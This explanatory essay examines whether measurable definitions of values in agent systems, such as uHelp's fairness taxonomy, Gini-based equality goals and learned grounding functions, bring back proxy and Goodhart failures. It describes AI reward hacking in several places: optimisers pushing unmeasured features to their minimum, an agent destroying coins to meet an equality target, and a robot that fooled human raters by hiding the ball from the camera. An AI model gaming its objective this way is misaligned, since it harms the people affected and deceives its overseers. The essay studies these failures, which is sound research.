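# Do measurable definitions of values bring back proxy objectives and Goodhart failures?

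## How an agent model gives a value a measurable meaning

Value-aware agents are computer programs that take human values such as fairness or equality into account when they act. A program cannot work with the word alone, so its designers tie it to something the program can observe. In an app for neighbours to help each other, for example, fairness might mean that nobody asks for help more often than they offer it. A value's grounding is the observable property or function that defines the value in a given system. The intended value, if there is such a thing, is what the people who named the value meant by it or would endorse on reflection. Economists and AI researchers have both found measures that tracked a goal well enough until somebody made the measure itself the aim. A grounding looks, at least on its face, like another such measure, so a system that works to satisfy it might stop serving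 the intended value.

Much of the work on groundings comes from research on multiagent systems, in which several agents (programs, people or both) act in a shared environment. Designers in this field could already guide an agent by giving it a utility to maximise, rules to follow, or beliefs, goals and intentions loosely modelled on a person's. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, want to add values to these options, partly so that a system can show the people it affects how values influenced its choices.

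Earlier programs often represented values only as tags. A programmer marked one option as fair and another as unfair, and the program preferred the fair one. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) object that such tags play no part in the agent's own reasoning. An agent that has only tags cannot assess an option that nobody has tagged.

That gap matters most for norms. A norm is a rule of a society of agents that makes some actions more likely through permission, prohibition, reward or punishment. For example, a help-exchange app might have a norm of refusing new requests from members who have never offered anything. Norms apply to the whole society, whereas each agent holds its own values, and Montes and colleagues regard a norm as moral only to the extent that its effects agree with the members' values. On this view, an agent comparing two norms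 has to work out how fair, or how equal, the outcome of each one is, and it needs a grounding to do that.

### The value taxonomy

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) presents the most fully developed scheme for giving a value a measurable meaning. Nardine Osman of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona and Mark d'Inverno of Goldsmiths in London arrange values in a taxonomy, which they illustrate with uHelp, an app that Osman's institute built. People use uHelp to find help within their social network, such as someone to cover a shift tomorrow or lend chairs for a party.

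Fairness came up as an important value when the developers met potential users. A community of single mothers wanted to keep out greedy members who ask for help and never give it, so for them fairness meant balanced give and take. This definition didn't suit a group of volunteers supporting older people, because the older people would mostly ask for help and rarely offer any. The volunteers wanted the work to be divided evenly among those doing the helping.

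In the taxonomy, arrows run from general concepts to more specific ones and never loop back. “Fairness” is at the top, with “balanced give and take” and “balanced division of labour” below it. These are label nodes, which name abstract concepts. A concept may have more than one parent, as “equal treatment” does under both “equality” and “social justice”. Property nodes are conditions that a program can check automatically. Osman and d’Inverno allow them only as leaves, with nothing more specific below them.

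For uHelp, Osman and d'Inverno give three properties. The first is that a member's requests for help stay in proportion to the number of times the member has offered help. The second is the same, except that it counts only the times the member was chosen to help, since not everyone who volunteers gets picked. The third is that tasks fall evenly on the volunteers. Another label in the taxonomy, "fair reward", has no property beneath it, and Osman and d'Inverno accept that some concepts may stay abstract for a while. They have stakeholders discuss and agree on the abstract concepts, while engineers define the properties.

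Each node can carry an importance, which in Osman and d'Inverno's examples is a number from −1 to 1, with negative numbers showing opposition to a value. A parent's importance is the average of its children's, so a concept with two children at 0.8 and 0.7 has an importance of 0.75. They arrive at averaging from a few modest requirements. The order of the children should make no difference, children of equal importance should give the parent that same importance, and raising a child's importance should never lower the parent's. It follows that a parent's importance never falls outside the range of its children's. Importance may also vary with the community, so that one general taxonomy yields a different version for each context.

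People enter some of these numbers, or a program learns them from past interactions, and an algorithm fills in the rest. The upper part of the taxonomy is mainly for people. Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that a machine might need only the property nodes to check behaviour, but the labels let a community see what it has agreed to and argue about it.

The degree of satisfaction is a number for how far somebody's behaviour meets a property. For an even split of work, a program first measures the difference, Δ, between the actual distribution of tasks and a perfectly even one. Osman and d'Inverno suggest standard statistical distances for this, such as the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how much work would have to change hands to make all shares equal. The designers also set a tolerance, ε, which is the largest difference they still count as even. Up to that tolerance, the degree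 of satisfaction is 1 − Δ/ε, so it falls from 1 for a perfectly even split to 0 when the difference equals the tolerance. For example, if the tolerance were 0.2 and the measured difference 0.02, the degree would be 1 − 0.02/0.2 = 0.9. Beyond the tolerance, the number is negative and reaches −1 at the largest difference the designers have provided for. The designers have to choose both the tolerance and this maximum for each application.

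The alignment score puts all this together. It says how far behaviour satisfies the groundings, weighted by their importance. For each property node *p*, the program multiplies the importance *I(p)* by the degree of satisfaction *s(p)*. It then adds up the products and divides by the number of property nodes, *n*:

$$\text{alignment score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p} I(p)\, s(p)$$

Osman and d'Inverno give the example of a mutual-aid community with two properties. The first, requests in proportion to offers, has an importance of 1, and the second, an even spread of tasks, has an importance of 0.5. The community's incentives to volunteer work only moderately well, so the first property has a satisfaction of 0.5. Its norms for spreading tasks work better, so the second has a satisfaction of 0.9. The score is the average of importance times satisfaction, (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

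A score of 0.475 is hard to interpret on its own. Osman and d'Inverno call the formula a weighted average, but they divide by the number of properties instead of the sum of the weights. A community that satisfied both properties perfectly would therefore score (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, not 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights would have turned 0.475 into about 0.63. Their choice also means that adding a property to the taxonomy can lower a community's score even if nobody behaves any worse. If the community adds a third property with an importance of 0.1 and satisfies it completely, its score drops to (0.5 + 0.45 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.35. Within one fixed taxonomy, the ranking of behaviours is unaffected because the divisor is the same for all of them, but scores from different taxonomies are not directly comparable.

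Within a taxonomy, the importances determine how much a gain on one property makes up for a loss on another. In the example, an improvement of 0.1 in the balance of requests and offers adds 0.05 to the score, and the same improvement in the evenness of the workload adds 0.025. Such gains are limited because no degree of satisfaction can exceed 1. If the balance of requests and offers fell by 0.1, raising the evenness of the workload from 0.9 to 1 would recover only half of the lost score. "Fair reward" has no property node, so it adds nothing to the score whatever happens to it.

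### Goals with a degree of truth

Montes and colleagues instead start from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that values are abstract beliefs that hold across situations but take the form of goals in particular ones. They therefore give the agent these situation-specific goals. For example, gender equality becomes equal recognition for equal work, in pay and career advancement, in professional life and an even division of domestic tasks at home.

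Montes and colleagues use fuzzy logic for values because they think AI's traditional treatment of goals, as either reached or not, is too coarse. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to a degree between fully false and fully true. For example, the agent can compute the Gini index from who owns what, and use it to determine the degree to which the statement "wealth is equally distributed" is true. Each goal also has a threshold, above which the agent counts it as satisfied.

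The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. It is the average gap in wealth over all pairs of agents, divided by twice the average wealth. If four agents own 10 coins each, the index is 0. If one of them owns all 40 coins, it is 0.75, and with more agents the index for this extreme case approaches 1. Holdings of 5, 5, 10 and 20 coins give about 0.31. A low index means high equality, so the simplest way to turn the index into a degree of truth would be to subtract it from 1, which gives 1, 0.25 and about 0.69 for the three cases. The index depends only on relative shares, so it is the same for four agents with 10 coins each as for four agents with 1,000 coins each.

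### Grounding functions

A more general definition covers both the taxonomy's properties and the fuzzy goals. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of value names and a set of entities to assess, which may be routes, policies or sequences of actions. Each value has an alignment function, which assigns every entity a real number for how far the entity promotes or demotes that value. A grounding function is the list of these alignment functions, so with *m* values it assigns each entity *m* numbers.

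Their small example has two car routes and two values, efficiency and sustainability. Scores for both values are negative because they represent the travel time and fuel each route uses. The short route through the congested city centre gets −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. The motorway gets −2.1 and −1.2. A traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The motorway has the higher total, even though the city route is better on efficiency, the value the traveller cares about most.

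Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such sums depend on the units. If travel time is measured in a unit ten times smaller, the efficiency scores become −18 and −21. With the same weights, the totals are now −38 for the city and −43.2 for the motorway, so the traveller takes the city route even though nobody's values have changed. Saying that one value is "twice as important" as another has a definite meaning only once someone has fixed the scales of the groundings.

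The alignment functions do not have to be written by hand. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues train a neural network for each value on comparisons in which experts state how much more one sequence of actions promotes the value than another. They tested the method in two simulated settings, where the network had to recover a known set of scores.

### Proxies and Goodhart’s law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in that someone pursues or scores in place of the intended value. The term isn't necessarily a criticism. Montes and colleagues apply it to their own proposal, writing that an encoded goal “serves as a proxy for the value it is motivated by”. Institutions can hardly avoid using proxies. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains that people have to build their measures with limited time, information and money. For example, journal editors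 would like to know whether a finding will replicate before they accept a paper, but that information does not exist yet. Similarly, a standardised test can include only a limited number of questions.

Problems arise with optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for high scores on a measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model of a regulator who has a true goal but can act only on a metric because their knowledge is incomplete. The regulator sets a cut-off and permits only states of the world in which the metric reaches it. A higher cut-off leaves fewer states, so the outcome depends more on whether the metric still matches the goal in those that remain.

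A Goodhart failure, which some authors call proxy failure, occurs when optimising a proxy stops improving the intended value or makes it worse. For example, a uHelp member might offer help only at hours when nobody wants any. Her count of offers would rise and her requests would look well proportioned, but no neighbour would be better off. Manheim and Garrabrant define a "Goodhart effect" slightly more broadly, as a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and proxy caused by optimisation. A case can meet their definition but not the first, because the relationship may weaken considerably while further optimisation still improves the goal somewhat.

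Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and originated in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart said that “any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...”.

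Goodhart does not seem to have meant his law very seriously. A blog on central banking reposted a first-person account, apparently his own, without a source under the title *Goodhart's law* (2018). In it, the writer calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: “When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.” She was writing about the spread of audit in British universities, in *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997). *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, an article on EU law and recommender systems, presents both formulations and gives the usual explanation that people change their behaviour in response to the measure and so spoil it. For instance, researchers whose jobs depend on publication counts will arrange their work to produce publications.

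The popular wording of Goodhart's law is stronger than his own. He said that regularities "tend to" collapse under pressure when someone uses them for control. The popular version leaves out both "tend to" and the pressure, so read literally it implies that every target is flawed. Goodhart's wording is more useful for groundings because it leaves room to ask how much pressure a given grounding is under.

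### Judging, choosing norms and training

Whether a measurable definition of a value brings back Goodhart failures depends on how people use it. Some use it only to judge behaviour. Osman and d'Inverno work with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona on four values from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. They are developing software that gives the doctors feedback on how well medical decisions align with these values. The software scores decisions after they are made and does not select them. Pressure to optimise the score arises only if someone acts on it, for example if a hospital ranked its doctors by it.

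Others use groundings to choose norms. A program predicts the outcome of a candidate norm, by formal analysis or simulation, and checks how far that outcome satisfies the groundings. For uHelp, one could simulate a rule that blocks requests from members who never offer help, then a rule that assigns each task to the volunteer who has had the fewest so far, and keep the rule with the higher alignment score. Montes and colleagues want the agents to do this themselves. A human designer writes the goals that ground each value, and they think this keeps the designer in complete control of what the values mean. The agents then evaluate possible norms against those goals and agree on a set by voting, argument or negotiation. Different agents may have different groundings of the same value, so some may be subject to norms that conflict with their own groundings.

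The pressure in this case grows with the number of norms the agents search through. It also comes from the members of the society, who react to whichever norm is selected. If the app blocks people who never offer help, people have a reason to post offers, even insincere ones.

The most direct use of a value's grounding is to train or steer an agent. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes a numerical reward. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues turn each value's grounding into such a reward. Every action in every situation gets a score for each value, the agent's own weights combine these scores into a single reward, and the agent acts to maximize the total reward it expects.

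One simulation puts a firefighter in a burning high-rise, with seven possible actions and 1,200 possible states of the building, the fire and the firefighter's own health. The two values are professionalism, which means following good firefighting practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible, whatever the consequences. Evacuating the occupants earns a high reward for proximity but may earn a low one for professionalism if the fire is fierce and the firefighter knows little about the state of the building. The simulated firefighter plans over 50 actions and favours those with the higher expected weighted total of the two rewards, so its choices depend on how each value is grounded and weighted.

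## Why critics say a grounding is a proxy

An agent that maximises its groundings follows them exactly as written, including any mistakes. The published grounding of fairness for uHelp probably contains a mistake. Osman and d'Inverno write that fairness in a mutual-aid community means not asking for more help than one offers. But their formula divides requests by offers and treats the property as satisfied when the result is greater than 1, so the members who satisfy it are those who ask for more help than they offer.

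The formula for the degree of satisfaction repeats the reversal. If *R* is the number of requests divided by the number of offers, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest ratio the designers have provided for, the degree is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{R-1}{R_{\max}-1} & \text{if } R > 1 \\[2ex] R-1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the designers set the maximum ratio at 10. A member who asks for help ten times and offers it once has a ratio of 10 and receives the top degree of 1. A member who asks once and offers ten times has a ratio of 0.1 and receives −0.9. Someone who offers help and never asks for any receives −1, the lowest degree.

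The reversed ratio is very likely a slip, though the February 2026 version still has it. In Osman and d'Inverno's example, a community's incentives to volunteer bring satisfaction of this property to 0.5. But more volunteering lowers the ratio of requests to offers, so under the printed formula these incentives would reduce satisfaction. Human readers correct the ratio, perhaps without noticing, because they know the single mothers wanted to keep greedy members out. A program that chose norms by their alignment score would have only the formula, so it would favour norms under which people ask for a lot and offer little.

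Inverting the fraction solves this problem. Critics object that a formula can still leave out much of what its authors value, even when it expresses exactly what they meant to write.

### The objection step by step

The objection combines four premises:

1. A grounding mentions only a few features of the world, such as how often each member offers and requests help.
2. The intended value also depends on features that the grounding does not mention.
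3. Time, money and other resources are limited, so beyond some point an agent can increase one feature only by reducing another.
4. A strong optimiser makes every trade that raises its score, however small the gain and however much the trade costs in features outside the score.

Strong optimisation therefore takes resources from whatever the grounding leaves out. To establish that this is a Goodhart failure, critics also have to show that the losses eventually outweigh the gains.

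Defenders of groundings accept part of this criticism. Montes and colleagues write that an encoded goal "serves as a proxy" for its value. The three uHelp properties are all computed from counts of requests, offers and tasks, so lending a chair counts the same as covering a night shift. Neighbours presumably also care whether the helper turned up on time and did the job properly. These are unmentioned features, which matter to the intended value but do not appear in the proxy.

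The Gini index also leaves out total wealth. If four agents own 5, 5, 10 and 20 coins, a program told to promote equality could reduce the index to 0 by redistributing the coins so that everyone has 10. It could also reach 0 by destroying coins until everyone has 5, which halves the total wealth. If destroying coins takes less effort than moving them, a strong optimiser with other uses for that effort will destroy them. A defender might reasonably reply that prosperity is a separate value and should have its own grounding. But the agent then needs both groundings, and the objection applies to whatever the full set still omits.

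In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth illustrates the intuition with a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. Russell compared this to the genie in the lamp: “you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want.”

### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

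Russell said this "often" happens. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a model in which one can prove when it does. In the model, a human wants a robot to improve the world. The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature the human cares about, and more of any feature is always better. Each feature has a lowest possible value, called its floor. Raising any feature uses resources, and only states that fit within a fixed supply of resources are possible.

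The human cannot list all the features that matter, so the robot receives a subset proxy, which leaves out at least one of them. The robot then changes the world bit by bit, within the budget, until the proxy is as high as it can go. These are the model's only assumptions about how the robot optimizes the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The example represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four numbers to total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy. In their plot, the true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell.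 The same thing eventually happened for every possible pair of features.

The best possible state has all four features at 5, for a total of 20. If no feature can go below zero, maximizing the proxy puts revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

Their first theorem generalises this by showing that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its floor in that state. Suppose the robot has settled on a state in which some unmentioned feature, such as diversity, is above its floor. The robot could reduce diversity slightly without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on diversity. It could then spend the freed budget on revenue, which would raise the proxy. The state therefore didn't have the highest possible proxy value, so the robot can't have settled on it.

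The proof depends on three assumptions: reducing a feature frees resources, the robot can move resources in small amounts, and raising a mentioned feature always raises the proxy. It doesn't depend on how much the human cares about any feature, so, as Neth notes, it also applies to some proxies that merely correlate with the goal. If the human cares only about one feature and the proxy measures only another, the robot will reduce the first to its minimum to get more of the second, even if the two were closely correlated in the past.

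The uHelp alignment score doesn't fully meet these assumptions, because no degree of satisfaction can exceed 1. Once every property reaches 1, more resources can't raise the score, and the last step of the proof fails. Optimizing the score then no longer drives the usefulness of the help to its minimum, but it doesn't protect usefulness either, because a community with good help gets the same score as one with useless help. If the budget runs out before every property reaches 1, the argument still works.

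### When the loss outweighs the gain

A feature can be at its minimum without any loss of overall value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves write that the outcome of their first theorem "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth gives a simple case in which it is optimal. The true value is *x* + 2*y*, the budget limits *x* + *y* to at most 5, and the proxy is *y* alone. Maximising the proxy gives *y* = 5 and *x* = 0, for a true value of 10. This is the highest value possible, because a unit of *y* uses the same amount of the budget as a unit of *x* and is worth twice as much.

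His main example makes the trade less favourable. Somebody cares about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and the true value is their sum. Neither can fall below zero, and resources are limited as follows:

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Each additional unit of happiness uses twice as much of the budget as the unit before, and the same is true of beauty. The best state therefore has equal amounts of both. Then 2<sup>*x*</sup> and 2<sup>*y*</sup> are both 10, so *x* and *y* are both about 3.32 and their total is about 6.64.

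Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy measures only happiness. The proxy is highest when beauty is zero. Since 2<sup>0</sup> is 1, this leaves 19 for happiness, and *x* is about 4.25. The true value is then also about 4.25, well below the maximum possible 6.64.

This can be better or worse than doing nothing, depending on the starting point. The true value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the starting state has 3 units of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it has 2. The following table traces a route from the 3-unit start, assuming the optimiser uses up the spare budget before it reduces beauty.

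| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare budget used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving up the first unit of beauty adds about 0.42 units of happiness, while giving up the last adds only 0.08. The proxy rises at every stage, so anyone watching only the proxy would see steady progress. Even from the worse starting point, most of the benefit comes early. The optimiser can raise happiness from 2 to 4 without changing beauty, which brings the true value to 6, but it then loses most of that gain.

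Neth uses the example to define two measures of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the difference in value between the best possible state and the one that maximises the proxy, here about 2.39. This is the most that anyone should be willing to give up to learn the true value function and maximise that instead. Actual proxy loss compares the result with the starting point. It is about 1.75 from the better starting point and −0.25, a gain, from the worse one.

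#### The compactness condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed compactness as a general condition under which optimising a subset proxy does harm. It applies to the set of states that are within the budget and have at least a given level of value, ignoring the floors. For every such level, the set must include its own boundary and not extend forever in any direction. Loosely speaking, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either over budget or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns tend to produce compactness, because each further increase in a feature then uses more of the budget or adds less value.

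In their second theorem, they prove that if compactness holds, optimising any subset proxy will eventually push the true value below any given level, as long as the floor of a feature the proxy omits is low enough. If beauty in Neth's example could fall to −10, the optimiser would give up ten more units of it for less than 0.08 additional units of happiness, and the true value would be about −5.7. Because the budget caps happiness at about 4.32, lowering the floor further would reduce the true value without limit.

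One of Neth's two criticisms of this condition is that it doesn't guarantee any harm. In his example compactness holds, but optimising from 2 units of each still leaves things slightly better than before, because beauty cannot go below zero. The theorem shows what would happen if such minimum values were low, and in a real case they may not be.

The other criticism is that compactness excludes reasonable value functions, including every one with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose no state can be worth less than zero. The set of feasible states worth at least zero then includes states in which beauty is at minus one million, so the set extends forever and isn't compact. Neth shows that the original problem can remain when compactness fails, using an example that squeezes the total of happiness and beauty into the range between 0 and 1 while keeping the ranking of all states the same.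 The optimiser still ends up with no beauty, which is still worse than the balanced state.

#### Two balance conditions

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every best possible state has at least one unmentioned feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy reduces all unmentioned features to their floors, so under Minimal Balance it can't produce a best state. The happiness example meets this condition because its best state has 3.32 units of beauty, but the case with *x* + 2*y* doesn't because its best state has none of the unmentioned feature.

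Missing the best possible state is a weak objection, however, because almost everything people do misses it. Actual Balance instead compares outcomes with the current state. It requires that the proxy omit a feature that is currently above its floor and so important that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the current one. If this is true, maximising the proxy must end in a state worse than the starting point. In the example, no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for the start with 3 units of each, worth 6, but fails for the start with 2 units of each, worth 4.

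This lets critics ask more precisely whether a grounding omits something that people already have and could not do without. In an established uHelp community, the usefulness of the help seems to be such a feature. If half of the volunteers never turned up, no ratio of offers to requests would make up for it. A new community where nobody has helped anyone yet has much less to lose, and even a crude count of offers might improve matters. Some features fail the test because people care only a little about them and would happily give them up for more help. Actual Balance is plausible in many cases, but it needs an argument in each one.

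The balance conditions also require less of the intended value than compactness does. Compactness requires a value function with definite numbers, though the zero point and unit can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Neth adds that the ranking may have gaps. Minimal Balance requires only a set of best states. A defender of groundings therefore cannot answer the objection by denying that fairness has a true numerical value. The objection requires only that the members can recognise a community with useless help as worse than the one they have.

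### Broad and narrow value functions

Neth thinks these results create a dilemma for anyone who wants to make decisions by maximising something. A broad value function, which includes everything that matters, may be a plausible account of what people value, but nobody can write it down. A narrow function, such as one that counts only money, is easy to write down and use, but it leaves out so much that maximising it eventually does harm.

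Groundings are deliberately narrow because a program has to be able to check them. The alignment score doesn't include the broad concepts at the top of the value taxonomy, so the dilemma applies to the taxonomy wherever someone maximises that score.

One way to avoid the dilemma would be to make an agent's preferences consistent instead of writing down a value function. Decision theorists have proved that an agent behaves as if it were maximising some utility function if its preferences meet certain consistency requirements, such as preferring A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C.

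Neth replies that consistent preferences guarantee that a system has a utility function, but not that the function is a good one. An AI system with consistent preferences could still kill everyone. If the system must instead learn people's preferences, the original difficulty returns, because learning someone's preferences amounts to learning their utility function. He sees more promise in changing the proxy over time or stopping when things get worse, although both require someone to notice that the proxy is failing.

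He also gives two reasons why the problem may be more serious for AI than for people who follow a metric. Developers often train AI systems with strong optimisation pressure, and a widely deployed system applies the same proxy in a huge number of places. A person who judges her health by her step count can do much less damage.

His conclusion is narrower than his paper's title suggests. He accepts that proxies can improve decisions in the short run and that using one may be fine if nobody optimises it too hard. The objection therefore applies less to a grounding that doctors use to reflect on past decisions than to one that an agent maximises.

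### What the model leaves out

The minimisation theorem describes only the end of the process. Without further assumptions about how the optimiser moves, we can't tell from it whether harm begins after ten steps or ten million. Neth acknowledges this and thinks it would be foolish to rely on the harm coming too late to matter, but the designer of a real system still needs to know when it begins. Neth takes the term "proxy failure" from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, in which John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) make a milder claim. They argue that rewarding or selecting by an imperfect proxy creates a pressure that tends to make the proxy worse, but that the failure is often only partial.

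The model also applies mainly to subset proxies, which leave out some of the features that matter. Its proof relies on an omitted feature, so it doesn't cover tradeoff proxies, which include every feature that matters but weight them wrongly.

Another simplification is that the optimiser always knows what its changes will do. Neth sketches a remedy in which each feature is replaced by its expected value, so "beauty" becomes the beauty expected on average. The proofs still work, but this version ignores any concern about how features vary together. For example, a volunteer scheme might provide enough help on average and still have all its volunteers drop out in the same week.

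A more recent model, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), centres on a designer who has to give an agent an objective without knowing which strategies the agent will find. The objective contains a limited number of bits of information about the designer's preferences. The agent learns how its environment works and then maximises that objective.

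Marklund and colleagues compare two extreme cases. In the first, an agent acts without knowing anything about its surroundings or what the designer wants. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for instance, would probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximises an objective unrelated to the designer's preferences and may rearrange the world beyond recognition. The researchers assume that the second case is far worse, and they define a catastrophe as any result below a threshold set between the two.

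Under these and some further conditions, they prove that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Incompetent agents are safe in this model. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

Their proof depends on the current world being much better than what an optimiser with an unrelated goal would leave behind. This assumption plays a similar role to Actual Balance in Neth's argument, so a reader who doubts that the current world is that much better has reason to doubt both arguments. The result also concerns extremely capable agents, and a program that compares a few norms for a neighbourhood app is far less capable.

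The theorem also applies only to objectives based on outcomes. Osman and d'Inverno point out that a property can instead be based on the action itself, such as a rule that lying is never acceptable. The theorem would not cover a grounding made up entirely of such rules. The uHelp properties are mostly counts of what has happened, so they look more like the objectives Marklund and colleagues have in mind.

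None of these models includes people who react to the optimiser. In a society governed by norms, such reactions may cause more trouble than the optimiser does. For example, insincere offers of help would spoil uHelp's measure even if the program searched only two or three norms. People can also limit the optimiser's control. Neth notes that a lack of control over the world might stop an optimiser from reducing every unmentioned feature to its minimum, but he thinks it unwise to count on this.

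The models also assume that the intended value stays the same while the optimiser works. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how a metric can change that value. In one example, two friends of a relative of Nguyen's skipped the opera on a long European holiday because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the daily goal on their fitness trackers. Nguyen calls this value capture: people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over their reasoning. In a 2021 talk of the same name, Nguyen said that this damages people's autonomy because they hand over deliberation about their own values. Value capture would also make a bad grounding harder to detect. If uHelp members came to see fairness as only a good ratio of offers to requests, asking them whether the app was fair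 would no longer reveal what the ratio leaves out.

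## Why defenders want measurable groundings

A designer can accept that a grounding is a proxy and still want one, as Montes and colleagues do. A bare label gives a machine nothing to reason with, and they think the other ways of supplying its meaning leave people with less control. Another defence is that a measure does little harm as long as people use it only to judge or discuss behaviour. A more radical defence is that there is no true value for a grounding to fail to capture.

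### A definition that people can read

A designer who wants an agent to reason about fairness has to give it more than the label. In a longer draft of their paper, Montes and colleagues compare two ways to do this. The designer can state a goal and leave the agent to work out how to reach it, or supply a large database of approved and disapproved actions, annotated with the values each one represents. For uHelp, the goal might be that requests stay in proportion to offers, and the database might hold thousands of past exchanges that people have marked as fair or unfair.

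Montes and colleagues see two problems with the database. First, the goal behind each action stays implicit, and perhaps even the designer doesn't know it. They fear that this would make a system hard to control, with possibly disastrous results where the stakes are high. Second, the notes are difficult to write, because one action can promote some values and neglect others, each to a different degree. For example, a volunteer who shops for a frail neighbour before helping people who asked earlier is kind but doesn't treat everyone equally. An annotator who can only mark the exchange as fair or unfair can't record most of this.

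When a goal is explicit, a program can check whether a system complies with it, and people can read the assumptions and discuss their weaknesses. If a community changes its mind about fairness, the designer can change the goal and have the agents negotiate new norms to suit it, without redesigning the whole system. Montes and colleagues also conclude that their agents have no moral agency. A human team always decides which values to encode and what they mean, so the team is responsible.

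Noriega and Plaza, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, describe how a group could arrive at such a definition. Their example is a system that coordinates a city's traffic, including self-driving cars. The system's owner, builders and users first agree on labels for the values, such as safety and fluid traffic. They then agree on features that would show whether the system supports each value, such as the number and severity of accidents or the average speed at peak time. The builders turn these features into scores and targets. Stuart Russell had asked for AI that is provably aligned with human values, but Noriega and Plaza ask only for an observable way to tell how far a system is aligned with a chosen list of values.

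Defenders expect people to disagree about what values mean. "Safety" probably means different things to different users, so defenders want the final assessment to include each group's own interpretation as well as the agreed one. They also want to ask whether the groups are satisfied with the system, for instance whether residents are happy with the changes, because the answers could reveal a problem that the agreed measure misses.

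The defence is most convincing here, because people can examine a written measure and point out its flaws. Suppose the city measures safety by the number of accidents. A resident can point out that accidents would also fall if parents became too frightened of the streets to let their children walk to school. Similarly, anyone who works through the formula in the uHelp paper can find that its ratio is reversed. Such a mistake would be much harder to find among the millions of numbers in a neural network.

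But somebody has to look for the errors, and the reversed ratio survived a revision. Critics can add that a readable measure isn't safer to optimise. The proof that a strong optimiser reduces unmentioned features to their minimum depends on what the proxy leaves out, and it applies equally to a formula that everybody understands. Controlling a definition also doesn't let a designer control how an agent satisfies it. A designer may know exactly what the Gini index measures and still not foresee that an agent will lower it by destroying coins.

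### Learned rewards and human raters

Designers who don't write down a grounding still need a way to tell good behaviour from bad. For language models, a common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from the model, and a program learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then pushes the model towards answers that the program predicts people will prefer.

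This involves at least two proxies. The predicted score stands in for the raters' judgement, which stands in for whatever the developers wanted. Either proxy can fail. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, a post on AI systems that learn human values, Charlie Steiner recalls an experiment in which people tried to use their judgements of a robot's behaviour to train it to pick up a ball. The robot fooled them by putting its hand between the camera and the ball.

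Researchers often say little about what such a reward represents. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) analysed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, drawn from research that cites four influential works on language models and human feedback. Of these papers, 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values, yet 90% treat values as measurable, 82% use preferences in their place, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation. The 79% figure is approximate because the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values.

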